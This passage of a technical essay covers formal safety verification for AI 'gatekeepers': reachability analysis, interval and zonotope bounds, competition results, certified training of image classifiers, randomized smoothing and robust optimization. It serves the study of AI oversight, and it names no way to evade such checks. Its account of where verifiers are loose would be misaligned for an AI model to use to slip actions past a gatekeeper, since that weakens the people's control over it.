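The usual method is *reachability analysis*. A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a drone's position, speed and tilt. The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the system can be in then, given its possible starting states and disturbances. Reachability analysis computes a region that is certain to contain this set. For machines with a neural network as their controller, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, use a loop like this one:

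1. Enclose the possible starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Enclose all the commands that the controller might give from states in that shape.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state that those commands could lead to, up to the moment of the next command.
4. Take the enclosure at that moment as the new starting shape, and repeat until the horizon, the length of time that the guarantee covers.

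The system is safe if none of the shapes touches a forbidden region. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) also checks that the last shape lies entirely inside the region the system is supposed to reach.

If f takes a set of states one step forward, the true reachable sets follow R(t+1) = f(R(t)). These sets can rarely be computed, because for most nonlinear systems no algorithm can always decide whether the system can reach a given state. A tool instead computes larger sets S(t) and ensures only that S(t+1) contains f(S(t)). This is enough for soundness, because each S(t) then contains R(t). But the tool treats any extra states in S(t) as states the system might be in, so S(t+1) must also include the states they lead to.

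### A square that grows as it turns

Suppose the possible states form an upright square one metre wide, which turns 45 degrees around its centre at each step. The true set stays the same size, but the tool can store only upright boxes. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 metres wide. At the next step the tool turns this whole box, including its four empty corners, and draws another upright box around it, widening it by a factor of √2 again. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 metres wide.

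Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*. Taking shorter steps, a common way to reduce numerical errors, makes it worse here. A turn by a small angle φ multiplies the box's width by cos φ + sin φ, so a full turn in 360 steps of one degree makes the box about 480 times too wide. As the steps get shorter, the factor for a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

With more variables, the bounds can widen more at each step. When a tool rotates a cube in d dimensions and encloses it in a box aligned with the axes, the width along each axis is multiplied by the sum of the absolute values in one row of the rotation matrix. The squares of those values add up to 1, so their sum is at most √d. A rotation can therefore double the width of the box at every step with four variables, and multiply it by ten with 100 variables.

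Bounds also loosen when a calculation uses the same unknown twice, which is called the *dependency problem*. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of numbers, treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1.

Treating related quantities as independent widens bounds especially in systems with feedback, where the command depends on the state. Suppose a controller removes half of any error at each step, so that x becomes x − 0.5x. An error between −1 and 1 shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that bounds the state and the correction separately adds a range of ±1 to a range of ±0.5 and gets ±1.5. After ten steps the true error is at most 0.001, but the tool's bound is about ±58. Everett and colleagues criticize earlier methods for similarly applying the controller's most extreme commands from every state, although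 a real controller would almost never give both extremes in the same state.

A tool can avoid much of this by dividing the state space into a grid and treating each cell separately. But with k divisions per variable, d variables give k^d cells. Ten divisions give 1,000 cells for three variables and a trillion for the twelve variables of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability usually solves an equation on such a grid. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) note in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* that it is accurate but scales poorly with system size.

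### Shapes that lose less

Much of this looseness is avoidable, because it comes from storing the set as a box. A *zonotope* is defined by a centre point and a list of line segments, and contains every point reachable from the centre by moving some distance along each segment in either direction. A square is a zonotope with two segments. To rotate it, a tool only has to rotate the segments, so it encloses the turning square exactly, however many steps it takes. The same is true of any linear system, in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables. Disturbances bring back some looseness, because each one adds segments and the tool has to merge some to keep the list short. Nonlinear dynamics also bend the set into shapes that a zonotope can't match.

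*Taylor models* deal with the dependency problem. A Taylor model of a function f consists of a polynomial p and a remainder interval I, such that f(x) always lies in p(x) + I. Since p is a formula in x, a tool can simplify x − 0.5x to 0.5x before substituting ranges. Only the remainder behaves like an ordinary interval. Huang and colleagues say Taylor models keep some of the dependencies between variables and limit how much looseness builds up much better than intervals alone.

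The remainder can still grow quickly. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) applied Polar, a tool based on Taylor models, to a system with two variables. Both variables start between 0.7 and 0.9, and a neural network steers them towards a goal region 0.4 wide in each direction. Between the third and fourth steps, the remainder for the network's command grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47. The remainder for the system's motion grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46, which by itself is more than twice as wide as the goal. A thousand simulations from the same starting region stayed much closer together. Most of the looseness in the bounds came from enclosing the network's output.

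Their remedy is to change the network. Before training, they group nearby states into cells and make the states in a cell indistinguishable to the network, so it gives one command for the whole cell. The tool can then look up this command instead of enclosing the network. The networks they trained this way performed about as well as ordinary ones.

Bounds can also be loose because a single shape has to cover two separate sets of states. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. Many tools use a single convex shape, meaning one without holes or dents. A convex shape that contains both paths also covers the obstacle between them, so the tool reports a possible collision. Rober and colleagues instead work backwards from the obstacle, enclosing all the states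 from which the controller would steer the robot into it. None of the robot's starting states is inside this enclosure, which proves that the robot is safe.

### Growth that no method removes

In a chaotic system, states that start close together move apart exponentially. If the distance between them doubles every second, then after 20 seconds an uncertainty of one millionth has grown to about 1. Even a perfect method would give bounds this wide, because the true reachable set is this wide. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten seconds.

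Engineers can check whether a wide enclosure comes from chaos or from a loose method by comparing it with simulations from many starting states. The simulated spread is a lower limit on the true spread, and the enclosure is an upper limit. If both are wide, the system itself is spreading out. If only the enclosure is wide, as in the experiment by Tian and colleagues, the method is probably too loose, although simulations can miss rare states.

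Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, derive an upper limit on the width of interval enclosures. Its exponential growth has three sources: how fast the system expands, how wide the starting box is, and how much error comes from enclosing the network. In a simplified form, the width after time t is at most

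w(t) ≤ e^(ct) w₀ + η (e^(ct) − 1)/c,

where c is the expansion rate, w₀ the starting width and η the error added per unit of time. If c is 0.5 per second, the starting width grows by a factor of about 150 in 10 seconds and 22,000 in 20 seconds. More computation can reduce η, and splitting the starting box reduces w₀, but neither changes how fast the system itself expands.

If c is negative, the system is *contracting*, meaning that its possible paths move closer together. The formula then gives a width that never exceeds the larger of w₀ and η/|c|, however long the horizon. With c = −0.5 and η = 0.1, η/|c| is 0.2. An engineer who can prove that the paths converge needs to simulate only one of them and can draw a shrinking region around it.

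The result depends on how one measures width. For the turning square, the distance between any two states never changes, so the expansion rate is zero when measured by ordinary distance. Measured along the sides of an upright box, the rate is 1 per radian, which again gives the factor of e^(2π) over a full turn. An engineer may therefore have to find the right measure to show that a stable system is stable.

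Chaos makes a guarantee vacuous only if the specification depends on details that nobody can predict. A limit on London's temperature can hold even though nobody can forecast its weather two months ahead. A proof of such a limit usually avoids following the weather step by step, for example by showing that the system can never leave a certain set of states.

### What current tools can verify

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. The 2026 results show that the number of variables is a poor predictor of difficulty. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), which covers linear systems, describes a problem about heat spreading through a block, where each variable is the temperature at one point. The tool CORA verified a version with 125,000 variables in about 20 minutes. It also verified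 a randomly generated system with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, even though the organizers had deliberately placed the forbidden regions close to the reachable set. Neither of the category's two tools produced a result for the million-variable heat problem.

For the largest systems in these results, CORA computes how far the reachable set extends in the few directions that matter to the specification, and none of the results uses a grid of k^d cells. Errors also have little chance to grow in these problems, because heat evens out and the random systems are built so that disturbances die away.

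Allowing for more possible disturbances can take much more computing time, even when the system is linear. One problem involves a vibrating beam with 2,000 variables and very little damping. The tool JuliaReach took 4 seconds when the load on the beam was uncertain but constant, and 869 seconds when the load could change at any moment.

The problems are much smaller when the dynamics are nonlinear. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem in which a car must follow a planned path through traffic without a collision, despite disturbances and measurement errors. The problem has ten variables, five for the car and five for the path. Three of the six tools verified it, in 32, 152 and 573 seconds. JuliaReach was the fastest, but it solved an easier version because it treated the disturbances as unknown constants.

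Another of their problems isolates looseness almost perfectly. Three chemicals react with each other, and their concentrations x, y and z change at these rates:

- x: −αx + βyz
- y: αx − βyz − γy²
- z: γy²

The rates add up to zero, so the total concentration is always 1, and a tool's bound on the total is loose if it has any width. Developers had to get this width below 0.00001 at 40 seconds into the reaction. For the hardest version, the four tools that work step by step took between 217 and 6,432 seconds. KeYmaera X, which proves theorems by manipulating formulas, cancelled the terms and got a width of zero in 0.2 seconds. A single proof covered all three versions of the problem.

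Neural controllers are harder still. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 problems with horizons of up to 40 seconds. None of the networks has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The tools settled many of the problems, sometimes by finding a real violation. In the airplane problem, for example, three tools showed that the controller breaks its specification, so a refusal to certify it would be correct. The more worrying cases are those where simulations suggest that the controller is safe but the tools struggle to prove it:

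| Problem | Variables | Commands within the horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 50 | Two tools verified it; a third managed only with starting ranges 100 times narrower |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 500 | One tool verified it, but only with starting ranges cut to 40% |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool verified it in full; one succeeded with half the range of starting speeds |

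The third tool's result for the quadrotor covers only a trillionth of the original starting set, because six of the variables have uncertain starting values and the range for each is 100 times narrower. A gatekeeper with that tool would have to refuse almost every flight that the other two tools could approve. These refusals would be vacuous in the strict sense, since the flights are safe.

The cart has a third as many variables as the quadrotor, but its controller gives a new command every 0.02 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this frequency makes the methods more conservative, because a tool has to enclose the network again for every command. The specification is also strict, requiring the cart and pole to settle within 0.001 of their targets.

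In the docking problem, simulated spacecraft appeared stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues mainly blame the specification, a speed limit that gets stricter as the spacecraft approaches its target. The margin is also small. At the nearest starting point, the limit is about 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted start is about 0.396, so a bound only 2% too high would fail. Halving the range of starting speeds leaves a much larger margin, which helps explain why JuliaReach could verify that version.

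Training also affects how long a controller takes to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a navigation robot with an ordinary controller, but just over 2 seconds with one trained on whole sets of states. The tools have improved more slowly, and they settled essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some.

A gatekeeper could avoid enclosing the AI's network by requiring a fixed plan, since the commands would then be known in advance. But this would give up feedback, which keeps the true reachable set small. The car in the traffic problem faces an unknown disturbance of up to 0.3 metres per second squared in its acceleration. Without corrections, this disturbance alone could put the car 15 metres from its planned position after 10 seconds. And if the world model is a neural network, the verifier has to enclose that network at every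 step even with a fixed plan.

### When the model's errors have probabilities

All these methods assume that the equations, with their stated disturbances, cover everything that can happen. Often a modeller can say only that they probably do. Suppose that at each step, if the model has held so far, the probability that the world does something outside it is at most ε. The model then holds for all n steps with probability at least

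(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.99 after 10 steps, 0.90 after 100 and about 0.37 after 1,000. Even if the verifier proves that harm is impossible within the model, it can guarantee only that the probability of harm over 1,000 steps is at most 0.63. A controller that gives ten commands a second completes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

A simpler bound adds up the errors, so the probability of leaving the model is at most nε. With ε = 0.001, this reaches 1 after 1,000 steps and the bound is trivial, but it needs a weaker assumption. Suppose every run of 1,000 steps leaves the model exactly once, at a random step. The chance of leaving at any given step is 0.001, so nε correctly allows for a departure in every run. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ would be wrong here, because a run that stays in the model for the first 999 steps is certain to leave it on the last.

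These figures are far from what a strict gatekeeper needs. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, an error of 0.001 is already too large for a single step. A guarantee over 1,000 steps would need an ε of about 1 in 10 million. To show this by observation alone, with 95% confidence, developers would have to watch about 30 million independent steps without once seeing the world deviate from the model.

The bound may still be very loose, because it counts every departure from the model as harm. If only one departure in 10,000 causes harm, the true probability of harm over 1,000 steps is about 1 in 10,000, while the bound remains 0.63. The verifier can take the rarity of harmful departures into account only if the model also covers what happens after a departure.

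The horizon matters just as much when the model is perfectly accurate. The battery's gatekeeper could approve a command to charge for an hour because the cooling pump fails in only one such hour out of 50,000. If it approves five of these commands a day, the bound on the probability of harm over a year is about 3.6%. If the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 applied to the whole year, the gatekeeper could approve only five commands a year.

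## What certification has cost neural networks in accuracy

Engineers who can't verify a neural network can sometimes train a different one that is easier to verify, but it usually performs worse. The best measurements of this drop in performance come from image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a class such as "frog" or "truck".

Someone can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people don't notice. Researchers therefore look for proofs that no small change can cause such an error. In the most common version of the problem, each colour value may change by at most r. Colour values run from 0 to 255 and are usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so r = 2/255 lets every value move by up to two steps.

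A network's *clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its *certified accuracy* is the share that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Researchers often also report *accuracy under attack*, the share that the network still labels correctly after a program has searched for harmful changes. The search may miss some, so the true share of images that keep their correct label under every permitted change lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

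### A proof by hand

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) is the simplest way to get such a proof. Like the simplest tools for moving systems, it uses boxes, but it passes them through a network's layers instead of through time.

Suppose a network has two inputs, a = 3 and b = 1, and two neurons. One neuron computes a + b and the other a − b, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The network subtracts the second neuron from the first to get the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class. Here the margin is 4 − 2 = 2, so the label is correct. With r = 0.6, IBP proceeds as follows:

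1. The input a lies between 2.4 and 3.6, and b between 0.4 and 1.6.
2. The first neuron lies between 2.8 and 5.2, and the second between 0.8 and 3.2. Neither can be negative, so the replacement with zero has no effect.
3. The margin is at least 2.8 − 3.2 = −0.4 and at most 5.2 − 0.8 = 4.4.

The lower bound is negative, so IBP can't certify the label, even though the label is stable. The margin equals (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is never below 0.8. IBP's bound is too low because it combines the first neuron's lowest value with the second's highest, which is the dependency problem again. For changes of up to r, IBP's lower bound is 2 − 4r and the true minimum is 2 − 2r, so IBP certifies the label only for changes of less than 0.5, although the label is stable for changes of less than 1.

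The general rule has the same fault. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) explains that a layer with weights W multiplies the half-widths of the box by |W|, which is W with its minus signs removed. Uncertainties therefore add up and never cancel.

A different network could get the same margin with one neuron that computes 2b and another that always outputs zero. IBP's bound for that network is exactly 2 − 2r. The two networks behave identically on these inputs, but the second is much easier to verify.

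### What the proof costs

*Certified training* aims to produce networks that a verifier can prove robust. At each step, the training program calculates the worst result that the bounds on the network's output allow and adjusts the weights to improve it. *Adversarial training* instead uses the worst input change that an attack finds. It produces networks that resist attacks well, but verifiers can rarely prove anything about them in a reasonable time.

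Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared the two on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a "teacher" network adversarially, then trained a "student" of the same design to imitate the teacher's answers while keeping its own IBP bounds tight.

| Network | Size of change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
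|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0 |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The teacher's guarantee at 2/255 is vacuous because the verifier can certify almost none of the images, even though the teacher withstands attacks on 72% of them. Melis and colleagues extrapolated the teachers' zero scores from only ten images per teacher, with 1,000 seconds of verification allowed for each image. For the student, the verifier certified at least 95% of the images whose labels are truly stable. Certified training therefore closed nearly all of the gap between the images that are stable and those the verifier can certify, but it lowered clean accuracy by 9 points for small changes and 20 points for larger ones.

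The student also does slightly worse than the teacher under attack. Someone who cared only about resisting known attacks would choose the teacher, though a stronger attack might defeat it more often. The student's 65.1% holds against every attack of that size, including those nobody has invented yet.

An ordinary network, trained without regard to attacks, labels about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 among the 2026 results, 66.0%. The network that reached it has a clean accuracy of 83.5%, so it makes about three times as many mistakes on unaltered images as an ordinary one. A similar network for 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 35.5% and a clean accuracy of 57.2%, so it mislabels more than four in ten unaltered images.

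Certification now reduces accuracy much less than it once did when the input changes are small. In 2021, a leading IBP-trained network had a clean accuracy of 66.8% and a certified accuracy of 52.9% at 2/255. At 8/255, the same method already certified 35.0%, and the student network of Melis and colleagues certifies only 0.8 points more. The older SortNet certifies 40.4% at 8/255, but it uses a specialised architecture and does much worse at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at 8/255 has stalled.

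Kaulen and colleagues also found that published figures are too high, because researchers often choose training settings based on results on the test images. When the team chose the settings using separate images instead, the trade-offs got worse.

On an easy task, the loss in accuracy is very small. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the student network of Melis and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 98.9%, compared with 99.4% for its teacher. Its certified accuracy is 94.0%, even though each pixel value may change by 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white.

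### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

IBP gives some of the loosest bounds available, so training with tighter ones should help. Jovanović and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that if training always found the best possible weights, a method whose bounds are always at least as tight as another's would reach at least as high a certified accuracy. This is because the tighter method can certify every image that the looser one certifies on any network, including the looser method's best network.

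In practice, training with a tighter method often produces a worse network. Jovanović and colleagues tested hBox, which is strictly tighter than IBP, and got lower certified accuracy. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that seems to improve the bound. This works best when the bound changes smoothly and depends on the weights in a simple way, but tighter bounds often lack these properties.

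Some tighter methods replace a neuron's bent response curve with a straight line that lies below it. If the neuron's input ranges from −1 to slightly less than 1, they use a flat line at zero, which gives a lower bound of 0. If the range extends slightly above 1, they switch to a sloping line, and the lower bound drops to −1. A tiny change in a weight can therefore make the bound jump, and the bound's gradient just before the jump does not show that it is coming. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives looser bounds, but they do not jump in this way.

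The best current methods use IBP during training and tighter bounds only afterwards. Many of them minimize a mixture,

(1 − w) × loss under attack + w × IBP's bound on the loss,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. For w below 1, the mixture is no longer a sound bound on the worst-case loss, but this does no harm because a verifier checks the finished network separately. Melis and colleagues tried values of w from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on photographs in 200 classes. As w fell, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy rose too at first, then collapsed. A little pressure to be verifiable was enough, and more of it made the network worse at its task without making more of its answers provable.

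However, De Palma (2026) says in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that making a network verifiable still lowers its clean accuracy significantly. The two-neuron example suggests one reason. Networks often subtract one large quantity from another to detect a small difference, and IBP penalizes this even when the uncertainties cancel. A network trained to avoid such subtractions has fewer ways to distinguish one class from another.

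Certified accuracy also depends on computing time. Ladner and colleagues report that a wider version of their best network has a higher clean accuracy of 85.4% but a lower certified accuracy of 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the wider network's images, compared with 7% for the narrower one. The wider network may be just as stable, but its stability is harder to prove. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,585 hours verifying the networks from one training method at 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 reduced this to 227 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged, so they suggest aiming for networks that are quick to verify.

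### Certifying by adding noise

*Randomized smoothing* avoids analysing the inside of the network. It adds random noise to a picture many times, asks the network for a label each time, and answers with the most common label. The noise for each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The answer is then stable within the radius

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

as *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet make models secure, sets out. Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

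The formula works because changing the picture only shifts the bell curve. A label's probability has to fall from 0.99 to 0.5 before another label can overtake it, and a shift of less than 2.33 standard deviations can't lower it that far.

The radius here is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it isn't comparable with the per-value limits above. Changing each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 moves the picture a distance of about 0.43. A picture from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only a third of one colour step within a distance of 0.5.

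The guarantee comes from samples, so there is a small probability δ that it is wrong. Certifying one picture typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). The provable radius grows slowly as samples are added. If δ = 0.001 and all samples agree, the largest provable radius is about 2.5σ with 1,000 samples and 3.8σ with 100,000.

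More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognize, and a network not trained on noisy pictures classifies them poorly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results from 2019 and 2020 for CIFAR-10 with the sum of all changes limited to 0.5. Networks trained without noise had a certified accuracy of 10–13%, hardly better than guessing. With noisy training, the best of these older methods reached 69.8%, which fell to 29.2% when the limit rose to 3.

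Smoothing works with networks of any size, so it gave the first strong results for ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images against changes up to a distance of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reached 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classifying each image. The best ordinary networks label about 90% of ImageNet images correctly.

Another approach limits how fast a network's scores can change as the picture changes. If the margin is 2 and can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, the label is stable up to a distance of 2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that nearly every standard network without attention layers has some such limit, and that checking a picture against a known limit takes only one run of the network. But if the margin could fall by 1,000 per unit, the label would be certified only up to a distance of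 0.002, so the hard part is building accurate networks with low limits. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with 1–2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, these networks improved certified accuracy at a distance of 1 by up to 8 points over earlier networks of this type. Their certificates need no random sampling and have no chance of being false.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

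VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify networks after training. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN. A selection of its results, as Ladner and colleagues report them, shows that a network's size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Network | Parameters | Values that may vary | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator followed by a distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
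| Aircraft taxiing controller with a learned camera simulator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Classifiers for photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 | 138 million | one pixel up to the whole picture | 18 of 18 |

The number of values that may vary and the kind of network matter more. The success rates aren't strictly comparable, because α,β-CROWN's own developers proposed the 100-class classifier and transformer problems and left out questions that were easy to verify. Another tool, Act, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems. A faulty proof could easily go unnoticed in the transformer set, because the set leaves out pictures for which researchers had already found a harmful change.

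Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one such answer, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. A sound method can still give false guarantees if the software implementing it has bugs. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

The transformers are particularly relevant because large language models use the same basic design with billions of parameters. In the competition's language problems, a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The tools verify only the classifier that reads those numbers, which has about 4,000 parameters, so the proofs don't cover the language model itself.

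AI may reduce the work needed to build better tools. Two researchers wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and it settled almost as many questions as the winner.

### How far the comparison with world models goes

A gatekeeper's verifier does the same kind of calculation and may use the same boxes and zonotopes. The tool CORA competes in both VNN-COMP and the contests for moving systems. In both fields, verification gets harder as the set of possibilities grows, and usually as the number of uncertain quantities increases.

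The results at 8/255 also show that better verifiers can't recover all the lost accuracy. Even a perfect verifier could certify Melis and colleagues' student network on at most 36.7% of the images, because attacks succeed on the rest. Similarly, if a world model allows too many possible outcomes, a better verifier can't certify an action that leads to harm in one of them.

Certification would probably reduce accuracy more for a gatekeeper in an open setting than for an image classifier. Researchers choose which changes to a picture are permitted, such as all those within 2/255 of the original, so they know the set exactly. A sound model of a street has to include everything that nobody can rule out. Even for pictures, physical changes are much harder to handle than abstract ones. One VNN-COMP problem tests whether a classifier gives the same answer when a camera moves or turns by a tiny amount,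 for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Within such limits, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 labels stable.

Certification should sacrifice less accuracy for models of engineered systems than for image classifiers. A battery or a power grid follows known laws, and disturbances in it often die away, as they do in the heat problem that CORA verified. No equation defines which arrangements of pixels show a frog, so the verifier of an image classifier has only the network's weights to work with.

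Certified training succeeds by changing the network that has to be verified. Developers can likewise change an AI's controller, and sometimes its surroundings, for instance by replacing unverified software, but they can't make pedestrians easier to predict. When the surroundings make verification difficult, a gatekeeper may be in the same position as the uncertified teacher, with many actions that are probably safe but almost none that it can prove safe.

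The taxiing problem in VNN-COMP comes closest to a world model. A learned simulator generates the image the aircraft's camera would record, and the controller steers by that image. The tools verify both networks together, so the proof covers every image the simulator can generate within the given limits. The proof was easy to obtain because only four numbers vary: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading, and two that represent all other differences in the scene. A guarantee about the real camera would also need evidence that those two numbers account for every other difference that matters.

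## Budgets of uncertainty and the price of robustness

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan factories, supply chains and power grids, encountered the problem of excessive caution decades before anyone proposed a gatekeeper for AI. In *robust optimization*, they look for the best plan that stays within its limits whatever values the uncertain data take. In 1973, Allen Soyster published an early version that protects a plan against every uncertain number taking its worst value at once. Such plans are safe, but they can be much worse than plans that assume the forecast is correct. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim named this loss and offered a way to reduce it.

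### Letting only some numbers go wrong

Suppose a plan consists of n quantities x₁ to xₙ, and the sum of aⱼxⱼ must not exceed a limit b. Each coefficient aⱼ has a forecast value āⱼ and may be wrong by up to dⱼ in either direction. Soyster's method requires

Σ āⱼxⱼ + Σ dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

The second sum is a reserve large enough for all the errors to reach their maximum together.

In the late 1990s, Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski replaced this box of possible errors with an ellipsoid, which leaves out the corners where everything goes wrong at once. The reserve becomes Ω√(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²), where Ω sets the level of caution. For suitable independent errors, the plan then breaks its limit with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2), according to the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010). But the square root makes a linear problem nonlinear and therefore harder to solve, especially when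 the decisions have to be whole numbers.

Bertsimas and Sim kept the problem linear. They assume that at most Γ of the coefficients reach their worst values, without assuming which ones:

Σ āⱼxⱼ + max over sets S of at most Γ coefficients of Σ_{j in S} dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

With Γ = 0, the plan has no protection against forecast errors, and with Γ = n, it is the same as Soyster's plan. If Γ is not a whole number, the plan also protects against part of the error in one more coefficient.

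More than Γ coefficients may of course be wrong in reality. Bertsimas and Sim prove that if the errors are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than dⱼ, the probability of breaking the limit is still at most

exp(−Γ²/2n).

The proof is short when every term dⱼ|xⱼ| is the same size. Let zⱼ be the jth error divided by its maximum, so zⱼ lies between −1 and 1. The plan can fail only if the sum of the zⱼ exceeds Γ.

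1. For any t > 0, the probability that the sum exceeds Γ is at most e^(−tΓ) times the average of e^(t Σzⱼ).
2. Because the errors are independent, that average is the product of the averages of e^(tzⱼ).
3. Because each error is symmetric and bounded, each of those averages is at most (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2, which is at most e^(t²/2).
4. The probability is therefore at most e^(nt²/2 − tΓ), and choosing t = Γ/n gives exp(−Γ²/2n).

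Bertsimas and Sim tried the method on a knapsack problem, where a planner chooses the most valuable selection from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. The items had forecast weights of 20 to 29, each uncertain by 10%. Trusting the forecasts gave a selection worth 5,592. Full protection reduced this to 5,283, a price of 5.5%. With Γ = 36.8 the selection was worth 5,506, a price of only 1.5%, and the probability of exceeding the limit was at most 0.57%. (They used a sharper bound for this figure. The simple formula gives 3.4%.)

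Even full protection reduced the plan's value only slightly here, because a 10% error in the weights forces the planner to leave out just a few items. The loss can be much larger when a plan has little room below its limit.

### A power line with 100 customers

The gatekeeper could not approve anything on the power line with a limit of 100 MW and a forecast of 80 MW, because the forecast had an error of ±25 MW. Suppose the 80 MW is the combined demand of 100 customers, each of whom may draw up to 0.25 MW more or less than forecast. Full protection requires a reserve of 100 × 0.25 = 25 MW, but only 20 MW is free.

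If the customers' errors are independent and symmetric, Γ has to satisfy exp(−Γ²/200) = 0.01 for a 1% chance of overload, so Γ is about 30.3. The reserve is then 30.3 × 0.25, or about 7.6 MW, and the gatekeeper can approve a request from the AI for up to 12.4 MW. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's ellipsoid gives exactly the same reserve here because the customers are all alike.

The tolerance θ now affects the result, which it couldn't when the model gave only a range. Making θ a hundred times stricter, at 1 in 10,000, raises Γ to 42.9 and lowers the largest request by only about 3 MW, to 9.3 MW.

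The saving depends on having many small errors. For identical customers, the budgeted reserve is √(2 ln(1/θ)/n) of the full reserve. At a tolerance of 1%, that is 30% with 100 customers and 3% with 10,000. But at a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the formula saves nothing with 18 customers or fewer, so it wouldn't help with an action whose safety depends on only a few unknowns.

The bound is still somewhat loose because it has to hold for every symmetric distribution within the range. If each customer's error were equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25 MW, a reserve of about 3.4 MW would be enough for the 1% tolerance. A modeller who could justify that assumption could admit another 4 MW.

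### How a common cause removes the saving

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. In a heat wave, all the customers turn on their air conditioning together. Suppose this happens in 2% of hours and pushes everyone to the top of their range. Demand then reaches 105 MW before the AI draws anything, so the true chance of overload is at least 2%. The gatekeeper used the budget to guarantee that this chance is at most 1%, so its guarantee is false.

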